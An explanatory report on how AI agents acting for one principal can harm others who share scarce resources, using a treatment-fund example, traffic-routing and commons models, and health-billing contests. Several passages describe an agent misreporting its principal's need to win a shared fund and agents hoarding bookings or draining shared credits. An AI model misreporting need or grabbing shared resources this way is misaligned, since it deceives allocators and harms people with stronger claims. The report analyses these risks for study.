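# How an AI agent serving one party can harm others who share the same resources

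## How serving one party can cost others

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal by planning, acting through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, checking the result and trying again. Most of the agents now entering use run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Firms and individuals already use them to process documents, answer customers, write code and arrange bookings. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Much of what principals want is in short supply, such as appointments, budgets, network capacity and officials' time. An agent can therefore do exactly what its principal wants and still leave people as a whole worse off.

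In a hypothetical case, a treatment fund has 40 units left. Patient A's agent claims all 40, which would give A a benefit of 8. Four other patients could use 10 units each and would gain 5 each, or 20 in all. If the fund grants A's claim, the total benefit is 12 lower than if it had treated the other four. The agent has made no mistake, because A wanted the treatment and the agent got it.

If A's benefit is 25 instead, granting A's claim raises the total by 5, because the alternative yields 20. The four patients still go without and are each as badly off as before. A claim can therefore harm others without reducing the total benefit. Someone who objects to A's claim because it hurts the four must object in both cases, while someone who cares about the total objects only when A's benefit is below 20.

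The fund, however, cannot look inside A and read off the benefit. It has to go by what the agent reports. Suppose the agent reports 25 when the truth is 8. The outcome depends on how the fund ranks the patients:

| A's true benefit | A's stated benefit | Fund ranks by stated benefit | Fund ranks by stated benefit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | A gets all 40; total 8 | The four get 10 each; total 20 |
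| 25 | 25 | A gets all 40; total 25 | A gets all 40; total 25 |
| 8 | 25 | A gets all 40; total 8 | A gets all 40; total 8 |

A fund that ranks patients by stated benefit puts A first, gives A everything and produces a benefit of 8 when it could have produced 20. Its records show 25, an apparent gain of 5. The fund would have made the same error with an honest agent, because A's true benefit of 8 is still more than the 5 for each other patient, and the ranking ignores the size of A's claim. Ranking by benefit per unit corrects this error if the agent is honest, since A then scores 0.2 against 0.5 for each of the others and comes last. But if the agent states a benefit of 25, A scores 0.625 and comes first. The better rule therefore gives A's agent a reason to lie that it didn't have under the first rule, when A would have come first anyway.

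An agent competing for a shared resource can misreport its priority or need, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government. The agent can develop this tactic while working, from the way it interprets its task, without the party it serves specifying it or even knowing about it.

### The basic terms

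The 20 that the four patients forgo is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party who chose the action. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the common definition of externalities as uncompensated costs to third parties that market prices do not reflect. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) adds that the affected people have not agreed to the effect, and it counts benefits too, such as the value to society of a research tool beyond what its developer earns. With AI agents, the word often brings to mind the electricity and water that data centres use. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) also includes the more local consequences of what agents do for their users, and A's claim on the fund is one of these.

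The fund itself is a common-pool resource, meaning that many can draw on it and whatever one takes is no longer available to the rest. A published treatment guideline is different, because A can read it a hundred times without using it up.

Global welfare is a stated measure of how well all affected parties do together. Here it is the sum of their benefits, though other measures exist, including one based only on the worst-off person. The word "welfare" suggests more than this sum measures. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use it for an aggregate measure of how far a group of agents achieves its objectives, and explicitly not for wellbeing. A sum of benefits is similarly limited, because it shows that a total of 25 is greater than 20 but not whether one person or four should receive the benefits.

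### Three routes to a loss

In the fund example, the resource goes to the wrong party. All 40 units treat somebody, and the loss of 12 is the difference between the best use and the actual one. Hammond and colleagues give a low-stakes example in which the resource may go to nobody. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Until it cancels, other diners find the restaurants full, while the restaurants hold tables for a guest who will not arrive.

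A different loss occurs when agents use up a shared resource. Reid and colleagues describe an organisation that gives a team of agents a fixed pool of credits for a paid online service, renewed each day. Each agent uses the service freely whenever that helps its own task, and none has a reason to economise. The pool runs out well before the reset, and every task stalls, including those of the agents that used little. The heavy users don't benefit either, and any credits spent on half-finished work may have been wasted.

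The same logic applies at a larger scale. *Social Impact*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, describes 100 people who can each drive or walk. Driving is worth 10 to the driver but does 100 of damage to the environment, which all 100 people share equally, so each driver bears only 1 of the damage they cause. Walking is worth 1 and does no damage. Whatever the others do, driving adds a net 9 to a person's own result and walking adds 1, so everyone drives. Each person then gains 10 and bears 100 of damage, ending at −90, whereas each would have ended at +1 if everyone had walked. The price of anarchy measures the size of such gaps as the ratio of the cost of the worst self-interested outcome to the lowest possible cost. One person choosing to walk would do little to narrow the gap here. Reid and colleagues point out that when one organisation's agents respect a shared resource,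 organisations whose agents do not will quickly extract more of it.

Finally, the parties can waste effort fighting over the resource. Suppose the fund sees through the false report and gives the 40 units to the four, but A's agent appeals, the four reply, and the fund's staff read all of it, which takes effort worth 3 in total. The units still go where they do the most good, but welfare is 17 instead of 20. The same thing could happen in US health insurance. Semuels (2026), in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, tells patients that insurers are using AI to deny care and that patients can use it to fight back. Effort is wasted when the two sides cancel each other out, but not when an appeal overturns a wrong denial, since that moves money to a better use.

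It helps to distinguish these losses because reducing one can increase another. If the fund demands more evidence to catch false reports, it will misdirect fewer units, but every claim will take more effort to file and read.

### Direct and social alignment

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals that people want it to pursue. Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment by whose goals count. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of what it imposes on anyone else. They use "operator" to mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system, and in the fund example A can be treated as the operator. A system has social alignment when its goals fit those of society as a whole, taking into account the interests of everyone it affects.

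In one example of the difference between direct and social alignment, a man named Mark develops a recommendation model to maximise user engagement on a social network. The model succeeds, but political polarisation rises steeply. If Mark finds this out and carries on, the model has direct alignment without social alignment, because it is serving his goal while greatly harming society. In a second example, the model and its effects are the same, but Mark is dismayed by the result. The model has then failed him as well as society, because the goal he gave it was narrower than the one he really had.

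A's agent is in the same position. If A wants the treatment and gives no thought to the others, an agent that secures all 40 units for a benefit of 8 is directly aligned. But if A would have stepped aside on learning about the four others, securing the units is a failure of direct alignment too. Direct alignment accounts for other people only as far as the operator cares about them. It coincides with alignment to society when the operator is a perfect altruist who reads society's wishes correctly. For everyone else the two can differ, and making the agent more capable or more faithful does not close the gap, because a better agent for A secures the 40 units more often.

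A socially aligned system can still harm others. Korinek and Balwit hold that society should weigh externalities, and that eliminating them all is not generally desirable. A system that displaces some jobs may be well worth having if it creates a great deal of value. By that reasoning, A's claim could be socially aligned when the benefit is 25. They also observe that most societies let firms take customers from one another, as long as consumers benefit and the firms obey the law, so a company's AI system can hurt its rivals badly and still be socially aligned.

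A harder problem is that society often has no settled view. Korinek and Balwit therefore set a modest test: a system violates social alignment only if its choice contradicts a ranking that society generally agrees on. Most people would probably agree that 20 spread over four patients is better than 8 for one. If the one patient would get 25 instead, some would still favour the four, and when people disagree enough, the test gives no answer. Adding up everyone's welfare always gives an answer, which makes that standard easier to calculate with but also easier to dispute. Neither standard settles whether A's own assistant ought to hold back, because that also depends on its duties to A.

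Many definitions of alignment in the technical literature are of the direct kind or leave the matter open. Hammond and colleagues conclude that even capable agents, each aligned with its own principal, may together produce disastrous outcomes. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews experiments that suggest the same, but fairly cautions that they use different notions of alignment and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The fund example does not depend on experiments, because the loss of 12 follows by arithmetic once A's agent attends only to A and the fund grants its request.

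### What delegation to AI changes

The conflict is older than AI, since a lawyer or a determined relative could press A's claim just as hard. AI first changes how much effort each attempt takes. Suppose a weak claim has a one in twenty chance of success, and success is worth 8 to A, so the expected gain is 0.4. If the paperwork takes effort that A values at 1 on the same scale, A will not bother. If an agent reduces that effort to 0.01, A will file, and then has good reason to reword the claim and file again. Twenty attempts, each judged afresh, have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success and take a total effort of 0.2.

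*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* observes that people could always submit hundreds of comments, applications or filings, but doing so took a lot of effort. Many institutions have relied on that effort to limit submissions, without writing a limit into their rules. Korinek and Balwit give the example of surveillance, which governments reserved for their most important targets when it took a lot of labour. A legal limit on mass surveillance would have been redundant then, but became necessary once AI reduced the labour required. Hammond and colleagues point out more generally that many processes in society work only because there are physical limits on the number of humans and how much they can do.

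Tedious forms were never a good way to screen claims for merit, because they deter sick and exhausted people with strong claims as well as opportunists with weak ones. When filing becomes easy, both groups file, and whether global welfare falls depends on how well the fund can tell them apart and how much time and money it spends trying.

Speed matters mostly because it leaves people less time to correct a problem. A person telephoning restaurants would reach a few in an hour, and somebody might notice the pattern. Agents can empty a shared pool before anyone has looked at the first warning. Reid and colleagues argue that failures among agents can spread faster than a human can intervene, and that oversight designed for human-paced escalation becomes overloaded.

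Once a developer has paid to train a model, copying it is easy, and many separate instances can run from the same specification. Hammond and colleagues expect networks of agents to be larger, faster and more densely connected than the human networks they replace. The copies may not be spread evenly over the population. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) raises the possibility that agents representing well-resourced users will consistently monopolise scarce things such as appointment slots. This is still conjecture about deployed agents, but if more attempts win more slots, users who can pay for more attempts will get more of them.

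The least familiar change is that the claimants may be nearly identical. Training a leading model is so expensive that few organisations can do it, so many agents will probably run on a handful of similar models. Reid and colleagues describe how such agents can make the same decision at the same moment by reacting to a common signal, without communicating. Human patients would hear at different times that the fund was down to 40 units, and some would wait, forget, or decide that others needed it more. A thousand copies of one model, given the same notice and similar instructions, might all file claims within a minute. Similarity could also encourage restraint. Hammond and colleagues discuss an argument from decision theory that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should expect the other to choose as it does, so if it holds back, the other probably will too. It is unclear whether deployed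 agents would act on that argument.

### Where the problem sits among multi-agent risks

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among groups of AI agents into three modes. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate in a way that nobody outside the group wants, such as when sellers' agents keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues classify the depletion of a common resource as conflict. They define conflict broadly as any outcome, among parties with partly opposed interests, that is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that someone could be better off without anyone else being worse off.

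Run-down stocks and wasted contests fit this definition well. All 100 drivers would be better off walking, and both sides of a pointless appeal would be better off without it. The fund example fits only if the parties can make side payments. Without them, once A has the 40 units for a benefit of 8, moving them to the four makes A worse off. The outcome is therefore on the Pareto frontier and does not count as conflict, even though the total benefit is 12 lower than it could be. With side payments, the four could each give A 2.5 of their benefit in return for the units. A would then have 10 instead of 8, and each of the four would have 2.5 instead of nothing. Patients can rarely make such trades over treatment, so a taxonomy based on the Pareto frontier leaves out some losses that a sum of benefits would include.

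Besides the failure modes, Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. Several appear in the cases above. The fund's inability to verify a stated 25 is an information asymmetry, and the similarity of agents built on one model falls under network effects. If principals keep the agents that take more, that is a selection pressure.

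Their list leaves out any risk that would arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. This matters for the fund case because the 12 can be lost with only one AI agent, if the fund is trusting and the other four patients fill in their own forms.

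## Why individually best choices overuse a shared resource

The treatment fund can lose 12 because one agent is persuasive and the fund trusts it. Most shared resources decline more gradually, as many users each take a little more than is good for the group. A user who held back alone would end up worse off. This is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, and how bad depends on the resource. On some roads, the loss is capped. In a pool that loses value with use, the loss grows with the number of users. A stock that has to regrow can disappear altogether.

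### Two roads and 1,000 drivers

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest case in 1920. Two roads lead to the same place. The wide road takes 1 minute however many people use it. The narrow road takes x/1,000 minutes when x drivers use it, so it takes half a minute with 500 drivers and 1 minute with 1,000. If 1,000 drivers make the trip and each wants the quicker road, they keep moving to the narrow one until all of them are on it. Each trip then takes 1 minute, nobody gains by switching, and the total travel time is 1,000 driver-minutes.

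If the drivers split evenly, 500 would spend a minute each and 500 would spend half a minute each, for a total of 750 driver-minutes. Nobody's trip would be longer than before. But the even split wouldn't last, because anyone on the wide road could cut their trip from 1 minute to 0.501 by switching roads.

Drivers notice only half of the travel time they add. When x drivers are on the narrow road, one more driver spends about x/1,000 minutes there and also adds 1/1,000 of a minute to each of the x other trips, or another x/1,000 minutes in total. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, call this second amount the "conscientious" term. If selfish drivers had to count it, for instance because of a toll equal to that amount, they would choose the even split.

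The price of anarchy is the travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible travel time, which here is 1,000/750, or 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos prove that it never exceeds 4/3 in a road network of any size or shape if the delay on every road rises in a straight line with traffic. They also assume that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, that the number of trips is fixed, and that drivers know how long each route takes.

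The proof, illustrated here with Pigou's numbers, starts from the equilibrium and removes half the drivers from every route. With straight-line delays, the remaining drivers are always in the best arrangement for their number, and their total travel time is at least a quarter of the original. Here, 500 drivers spend half a minute each, for a total of 250 minutes. The other half are then brought back in whatever way adds least to the total. Each returning driver adds at least as much time as a trip took in the equilibrium, here 1 minute, so together they add at least 500 minutes. Any arrangement of all 1,000 drivers therefore takes at least 750 minutes in total.

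Delay on real roads isn't proportional to traffic. Traffic engineers often model it as rising with the fourth power of traffic, so that a road stays fast until it is nearly full and then clogs. If the narrow road behaves like this, all 1,000 drivers still take it and still spend a minute each. But the best arrangement now puts 669 drivers on the narrow road, where the trip takes only a fifth of a minute, and the total falls to 465 minutes. The price of anarchy rises to 2.15, and it grows without limit as the delay curve gets steeper. However steep the curve, Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the total travel time at equilibrium is never more than the total for the best arrangement of twice as many drivers.

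A new road can even make everyone's trip longer, as the mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered in 1968. Suppose each of two routes consists of one narrow stretch and one wide stretch. The 1,000 drivers split evenly between the routes, and each trip takes 1.5 minutes. Then a new link, which takes no time to cross, lets drivers use both narrow stretches and skip both wide ones. Everyone takes it, the narrow stretches fill up, and every trip takes 2 minutes. Going back to an old route would also take 2 minutes, so no driver gains by switching.

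### How large the loss is on real roads

Measured road networks look much better than the worst cases theorists construct. In *When is selfish routing bad?*, Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017) calculated a price of anarchy of about 1.005 for Sioux Falls, a standard test network, at its median level of traffic, so a planner with complete control over every driver would cut total travel time by about half a per cent. They also prove that for a large class of delay functions, including fourth powers, the price of anarchy approaches 1 when traffic is very light and when it is very heavy.

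Pigou's example of two roads shows why, and also why the ratio can mislead. With 400 drivers, the best arrangement is for everyone to take the narrow road, which selfish drivers do anyway, so selfishness does no harm. With 10,000 selfish drivers, 1,000 take the narrow road and the rest take the wide one, for a total of 10,000 driver-minutes. The best possible total is 9,750, so the ratio is only 1.03, because coordination could not remove most of the travel time. Yet the drivers waste 250 driver-minutes, exactly as many as when there were 1,000 of them and the ratio was 4/3.

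Evidence from actual journeys is rarer. *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017) used data on students' commutes in Singapore to estimate an upper limit of 1.34 on the price of anarchy. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues cite a lower range from the same team, 1.11 to 1.22. In either case, the true ratio could be smaller. The students' median regret, roughly the time they could have saved by choosing better, was 4 minutes 40 seconds on trips that averaged about 29 minutes. Most kept to the same route day after day. Because many had a quicker option and didn't take it, they were not at an equilibrium.

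### Navigation apps

Navigation apps are meant to prevent that kind of mistake by finding each driver the quickest route. This pushes traffic towards the equilibrium, which may be better or worse than what habit produced. Suppose that Pigou's drivers know only the wide road unless they have an app. Total travel time is 1,000 driver-minutes when no one has an app, 750 when half the drivers have one, and 1,000 again when all of them do.

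*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome. The simulations used real demand for car trips and sent a growing share of cars along routes recommended by services such as Google Maps and TomTom. The other cars followed roughly the fastest route, with random errors to imitate human judgement. In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell at first as more cars followed the apps, but the gains usually shrank past a certain point, which differed by city and service. In Rome, four of the six services eventually pushed emissions above the level without apps, in one case by 9.1 per cent. In Milan, however, several services still cut emissions by 19 to 22 per cent when every car used them. An eco-routing service, which gives weight to fuel consumption, followed much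 the same trend, so considering fuel use on each trip did not prevent the crowding.

The crowding itself appeared everywhere. When every car followed an app, the number of road segments in use fell by up to 14 per cent, and traffic moved towards motorways and main roads. This seems to contradict the familiar complaint that apps fill quiet streets with through traffic. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* describes several French towns where traffic moved from main roads to secondary ones that were not built to carry it. *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016) also found, in a model of Los Angeles, that as more drivers used apps, average travel time and total distance fell but traffic on low-capacity roads rose sharply. According to a passage of that paper quoted in Boing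 Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018), cities were spending millions on infrastructure to steer the traffic away.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the studies' different assumptions about how people drive without an app. In the Los Angeles model, drivers without an app had limited knowledge of the small roads, so apps were almost certain to send more cars there. In the Italian simulations, they already knew the whole network fairly well. Cornacchia and colleagues also asked the services for routes based on typical traffic, which leaves out the detours an app suggests when it detects a jam. The Los Angeles result is more troubling for anyone who judges apps by their average effect, because the average driver gains while people on residential streets are worse off.

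*Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) gives a theoretical example with a freeway and slower parallel roads, in which travel times become equal once about 17 per cent of drivers use an app. A minority of drivers can therefore be enough to leave no route faster than the others. In the theoretical model in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023), drivers' reactions to live advice can leave some traffic stuck in a growing queue at the entrance to the network.

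The best field evidence comes from *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026), which describes a six-month experiment by Google Research in 10 large US cities. On some days Google Maps worked as usual, and on others it steered trips away from about 100 congested stretches of road per city whenever another route took a similar time. Fewer than 2 per cent of trips received different advice. Median speeds rose by around 2 per cent on the targeted stretches and by about 0.35 per cent across all affected roads, including those that took on extra cars.

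These gains are modest and reported by Google itself, but alternating the two versions day by day is a sound way to isolate the effect. The result also fits the theory. If 20 of Pigou's 1,000 drivers move from the full narrow road to the wide one, their own trips still take a minute, while the other 980 drivers save 0.02 minutes each. Total travel time falls by almost 2 per cent. Each of the 20 could get a slightly shorter trip by moving back, so an app that serves each driver separately would never suggest the move.

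Alexandre Bayen, who worked on both the Google experiment and the Los Angeles model, warned that if the approach makes roads noticeably faster, more people will drive and the improvement will vanish. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) quotes his remarks to SFGate.

### A pool that loses value with use

In Pigou's example, every driver has to travel and chooses only which road to take, but users of a shared server or a fishing ground also choose how much to use. Suppose several agents can each use as much of a server's capacity as they like. A unit of capacity is worth M when the server is idle, and each unit in use lowers the value of every unit by 1 because results arrive later. If total use is X, an agent that uses x units gets a total value of x(M − X).

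The group's total benefit, X(M − X), is largest when X = M/2. With M = 20, the group takes 10 units worth 10 each, for a total benefit of 100. If four agents share these units equally, each takes 2.5 and earns 25. If one agent takes 6.25 units instead, the value of a unit drops to 6.25. That agent then earns 39, a gain of 14, while the other three each drop from 25 to less than 16, a combined loss of 28.

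The others have the same temptation, so total use rises until nobody wants to add more. An extra unit brings its user M − X but lowers the value of each of the user's x existing units by 1, so a user stops adding units when x = M − X. Adding up all n users gives X = n(M − X), so total use is X = nM/(n + 1). Total benefit is then nM²/(n + 1)², which is a share of 4n/(n + 1)² of the maximum possible benefit, M²/4.

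| Users | Total use (M = 20) | Total benefit, out of a possible 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 89 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 33 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 4 |

A single user bears all the damage it does, so it stops at the right point. Each of four equal users bears a quarter of the damage it does and ignores the rest, and each of 100 ignores 99 per cent. The 4/3 ceiling has no counterpart here, partly because total use can grow and partly because the price of anarchy on roads compares minutes spent, while the comparison here is of net benefit. If each of Pigou's trips were worth exactly 1 minute to the driver, the equilibrium would yield no net benefit, losing all of the 250 minutes that the best arrangement would yield.

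In this model, each separate objective counts as one user, even if one company runs many agents. A firm whose four agents all maximise the firm's total return would take 10 units and earn the full 100. Four agents working for four different clients would take 16 units. A client can also gain by adding agents. If one of the four clients deploys a second agent that pursues its own returns independently, and the others adjust as they would to any newcomer, each of the five agents earns 11.1. That client's return rises from 16 to 22.2, while the other three clients' returns fall to 11.1 each and the total return falls from 64 to 56.

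### A stock that has to regrow

Fish, forests and groundwater take time to recover, unlike a server, which recovers as soon as its users leave. What users take today therefore also affects how much there will be tomorrow. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual model to the biologist Milner Schaefer, who in 1954 described a stock S that grows by rS(1 − S/K) in each round, where K is the largest stock the environment can hold and r is the growth rate per unit of stock when the stock is small. Total growth is slow when the stock is tiny, because there is little of it to multiply, and when it is nearly full, because there is little room left. Growth is fastest at S = K/2.

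With K = 100 and r = 0.4, the peak is 0.4 × 50 × 0.5 = 10 a round. Four users who start from a stock of 50 and take 2.5 each can go on for ever. If they take 3 each, they remove 12 a round:

| Round | Stock at start | Growth | Taken | Stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 12 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 48.0 | 10.0 | 12 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 9.9 | 12 | 43.9 |
| 5 | 41.8 | 9.7 | 12 | 39.5 |
| 10 | 28.0 | 8.1 | 12 | 24.1 |
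| 13 | 13.7 | 4.7 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 0 |

Growth hardly changes over the first five rounds, although a fifth of the stock has gone by then. After that, each round's shortfall makes the next one larger. In round 14 the users can no longer take 12, so they take what is left, which brings their total to 165. If they had taken 10 a round, they would have passed that total in round 17 and still had a stock of 50.

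Taking exactly 10 is risky too. If bad luck pushes the stock down to 49, growth falls just below 10 and the stock keeps shrinking, slowly at first. Taking 9 a round would let the stock rise to about 66 and settle there, high enough to recover from some bad luck.

The four users in the table take the same amount however scarce the stock becomes. In 1954 the economist H. Scott Gordon asked what happens when users respond to profit instead and anyone may join in, which is called open access. Suppose that a unit of fish sells for 1 and costs 30/S to catch at a stock of S, because scarce fish are harder to find. At a stock of 50, each unit yields a profit of 0.4. The profit attracts more boats, which reduce the stock until it reaches 30, where a unit costs as much to catch as it sells for. The boats can go on catching 8.4 a round indefinitely, but they make no profit. A sole owner would keep the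 stock at 65, catch 9.1 a round and make a profit of 4.9.

Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, popularized a starker version of this argument. A herder who adds an animal to a shared pasture gets all the proceeds but bears only a fraction of the overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. The incentive is the same as in the server example, but it doesn't always lead to ruin. Gordon's boats stop when fish become too scarce to pay for the trip. The stock disappears only if taking the last of it is worthwhile. Hardin's herders also have no way to limit one another, whereas the political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that had ways to limit their members' use of shared resources.

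### Why patient users may preserve what impatient ones destroy

Gordon and Hardin paid little attention to what users expect to get from the resource later. Suppose a benefit in the next round counts δ times as much as the same benefit now, where δ is between 0 and 1. A sole owner whose stock grows from 50 to 60 during a round can take 10 every round or take all 60 at once. Taking 10 every round forever is worth 10/(1 − δ), which is more than 60 if δ is above about 0.83. A less patient owner would do better by emptying the stock at once than by holding it at 50, even with no rivals.

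With four users, each gets 2.5 a round if they all hold back. If one stops holding back, it can take 52.5 in a single round, leaving the others with their usual 2.5 each and the stock empty. Holding back is worth 2.5/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, and this exceeds 52.5 only if δ is above 0.95. Selfish users can therefore preserve a shared stock for their own later benefit, but they must be more patient than a sole owner would need to be.

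Even then, restraint depends on what the users expect of each other. A user who thinks the others are about to empty the stock has no reason to leave anything behind, however patient it is. With the same users and the same stock, restraint and a scramble can both be equilibria. The price of anarchy is calculated from the worst equilibrium, so it would reflect only the scramble.

Economists have worked out more general versions. In 1980, David Levhari and Leonard Mirman analysed a fishery in which each user allows for how the others will react to the fish it leaves. Because rivals will catch some of those fish, each user leaves fewer than a sole owner would, though not necessarily none. Prajit Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram showed in 1993 that selfish users can fall short of the best joint result without exhausting the stock. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed such a case for four households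 that share an energy reserve. With δ at 0.95, four purely selfish optimisers kept the reserve going, and they ran it down only when later rounds counted for less. They needed less patience than the four users above, probably in part because a household has little use for more electricity than it needs that night and so gains less by taking extra.

How much weight an AI agent gives to future rounds depends on its task. An agent that stops after one job has no later rounds of its own to protect. Unless its instructions mention the principal's future needs, it may act as if δ were zero, even if the principal will need the same resource tomorrow.

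### What the models assume

All these calculations assume that users know their options and choose the best one. The Singapore students often didn't, and their mistakes could have helped or harmed the others. Mistakes can also spread demand out. In *Consequences of Optimality*, Das (2021) simulated 25 agents that each searched for the best solution to the same packing problem and used up materials as they went. The agents exhausted the most popular material after about 1,600 steps when all of them found the best solution, and after about 1,200 when some found it faster. When most settled for different, inferior solutions, consumption stayed well below the limit. This is weak evidence about real markets, because Das built the scarcity into the best solution, but it illustrates how more capable agents could put more pressure on the same resource.

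The 4/3 bound also assumes that each user is too small to noticeably affect delays alone. George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias proved in 2005 that the worst case for straight-line delays rises from 4/3 to 2.5 when a limited number of users each send a sizeable block of traffic along a single route. Size can also help, because a navigation company that advises a large share of drivers could reduce their combined travel time by considering how their trips affect one another, as Google did in its experiment.

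Other assumptions concern the resource. The road models fix the number of trips, so they leave out the extra driving that Bayen expects when roads get faster. The stock model gives users a constant growth rate, but real users have to estimate the rate and can guess too high or too low.

Finally, the users in these models are interchangeable, so the models measure only how much they take in total. The treatment fund's loss depends instead on which patients get the 40 units. A limit on total use would prevent the overuse of a server or a fishery, but it would not determine which patients the fund should treat.

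## Competing claims on health-care budgets

When a health fund can't pay for everyone's treatment, each claimant has a reason to put effort into influencing its decisions. This effort is a contest cost, meaning it goes into winning a share of a resource instead of enlarging the resource or using it better. Economists often analyse contest costs with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. In the model's simplest form, claimants respond to cheaper paperwork by producing more of it, so they spend as much as before. US health care is a good place to look for this effect, because hospitals, insurers and patients have all begun to use AI in disputes over payment.

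### A contest for a fixed prize

Suppose n claimants compete for a prize worth V, and each gets a share proportional to its effort. Each unit of effort, such as a page of supporting evidence, costs c. If the claimants submit X pages in total, a claimant that submits x of them gets Vx/X and spends cx.

An extra page brings a claimant V(X − x)/X², so each claimant keeps writing until that equals the cost of a page, c. If all n claimants are alike, each submits X/n pages and the condition becomes V(n − 1)/(nX) = c. The total number of pages is therefore X = (n − 1)V/(nc), and total spending, cX, is (n − 1)V/n, which does not depend on c.

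Suppose 10 claimants compete for a prize of 100, and each page they submit costs 1. Together they submit 90 pages, so each spends 9 to win 10. They would all be better off if they submitted nothing and shared the prize equally, but then anyone who submitted a single page would take all of it.

Now suppose AI cuts the cost of a page to 0.1. Spending stays at 90, but the claimants submit 900 pages. If reading a page costs the fund 0.05, its reading bill rises from 4.5 to 45, and the contest costs 135 in total, more than the prize is worth. If the fund then buys AI that reads each page for a tenth as much, its bill falls back to 4.5 and the total returns to 94.5, the same as before either side used AI.

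One side in a billing dispute may automate before the other. Suppose a hospital and an insurer contest a payment of V = 100 and divide it in proportion to the number of pages each submits. If a page costs the hospital c₁ and the insurer c₂, then in equilibrium the hospital's share is c₂/(c₁ + c₂), and each side spends Vc₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂)².

| Cost of a page | Hospital's share | Each side spends | Total pages |
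|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for both | 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 0.1 for the hospital, 1 for the insurer | 91% | 8.3 | 91 |
| 0.1 for both | 50% | 25 | 500 |

If only the hospital automates, its return after costs rises from 25 to 83, while the insurer's falls from 25 to less than 1. The two sides waste less on the contest at this stage because the insurer has largely given up. But the insurer can recover its 25 by automating too. The hospital's return then also goes back to 25, and the two sides produce ten times as many pages as they did at the start.

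### What the model leaves out

The model treats every page as noise, but real appeals also carry information, such as a test result the insurer never saw. In the treatment-fund example, a true document showing that patient A would gain 25 rather than 8 raises the total benefit by 5, which could easily justify the effort of writing and reading it.

The model also assumes that everyone can afford to take part. In equilibrium, each of the n claimants has V/n² left after costs. With a prize of 100, five claimants enter if just opening a file costs 4, and ten enter if AI reduces that cost to 1. In the model, the newcomers only reduce everyone else's share, but in reality they may include the people with the strongest claims.

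The total amount of money isn't always fixed, either. When a hospital bills for more serious illness, the insurer may pay out more overall instead of paying other hospitals less. Most of the US evidence is about this case.

### How AI affects a hospital's bill

US insurers usually pay for a hospital stay according to its diagnosis-related group, a category with a set price. The hospital uses billing codes to report the main condition and any secondary ones. A secondary diagnosis can move the stay into a higher-priced group, because patients with complications usually need more care. Coding intensity is how severe and complex a patient's condition appears in these codes.

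Hospitals use ambient scribes, AI tools that listen to the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the notes. AI coding software then searches the notes, test results and older records for diagnoses that the hospital can add to the bill. According to *Policy brief*, an article on ambient scribes and the "coding arms race", the business case for scribes has moved from saving doctors time to raising revenue.

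The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), which draws on a workshop of hospital, insurance and technology leaders, puts the time saved at about two hours per physician per year. It also describes a group of hospitals whose revenue rose by an average of $1,004 per provider per month after the group introduced a scribe. That figure comes from a study of one vendor's product and may not be typical, but it explains why a hospital would want the software even if doctors hardly noticed the time saved.

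### The insurers' estimates

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of health insurers, published two analyses of hospital bills in 2026. The March analysis, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), covered claims from April 2022 to March 2025 from plans with about 62 million members. It measured the share of stays each hospital billed as complex, among the kinds of stay that can be billed at more than one level of severity. That share rose from 46.8 to 59.8 per cent among the 10 per cent of hospitals with the largest increase, and from 51.2 to 55.4 per cent among the rest.

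The team estimated the cost by comparing what insurers paid with what they would have paid if the mix of complex and simpler cases had stayed at its 2022–2023 level. Inpatient costs per member rose by about 9 per cent between 2023 and 2024, and the team attributes about a fifth of that rise to coding intensity. This method removes the effect of higher prices but not the effect of sicker patients, who would also shift the mix towards complex cases.

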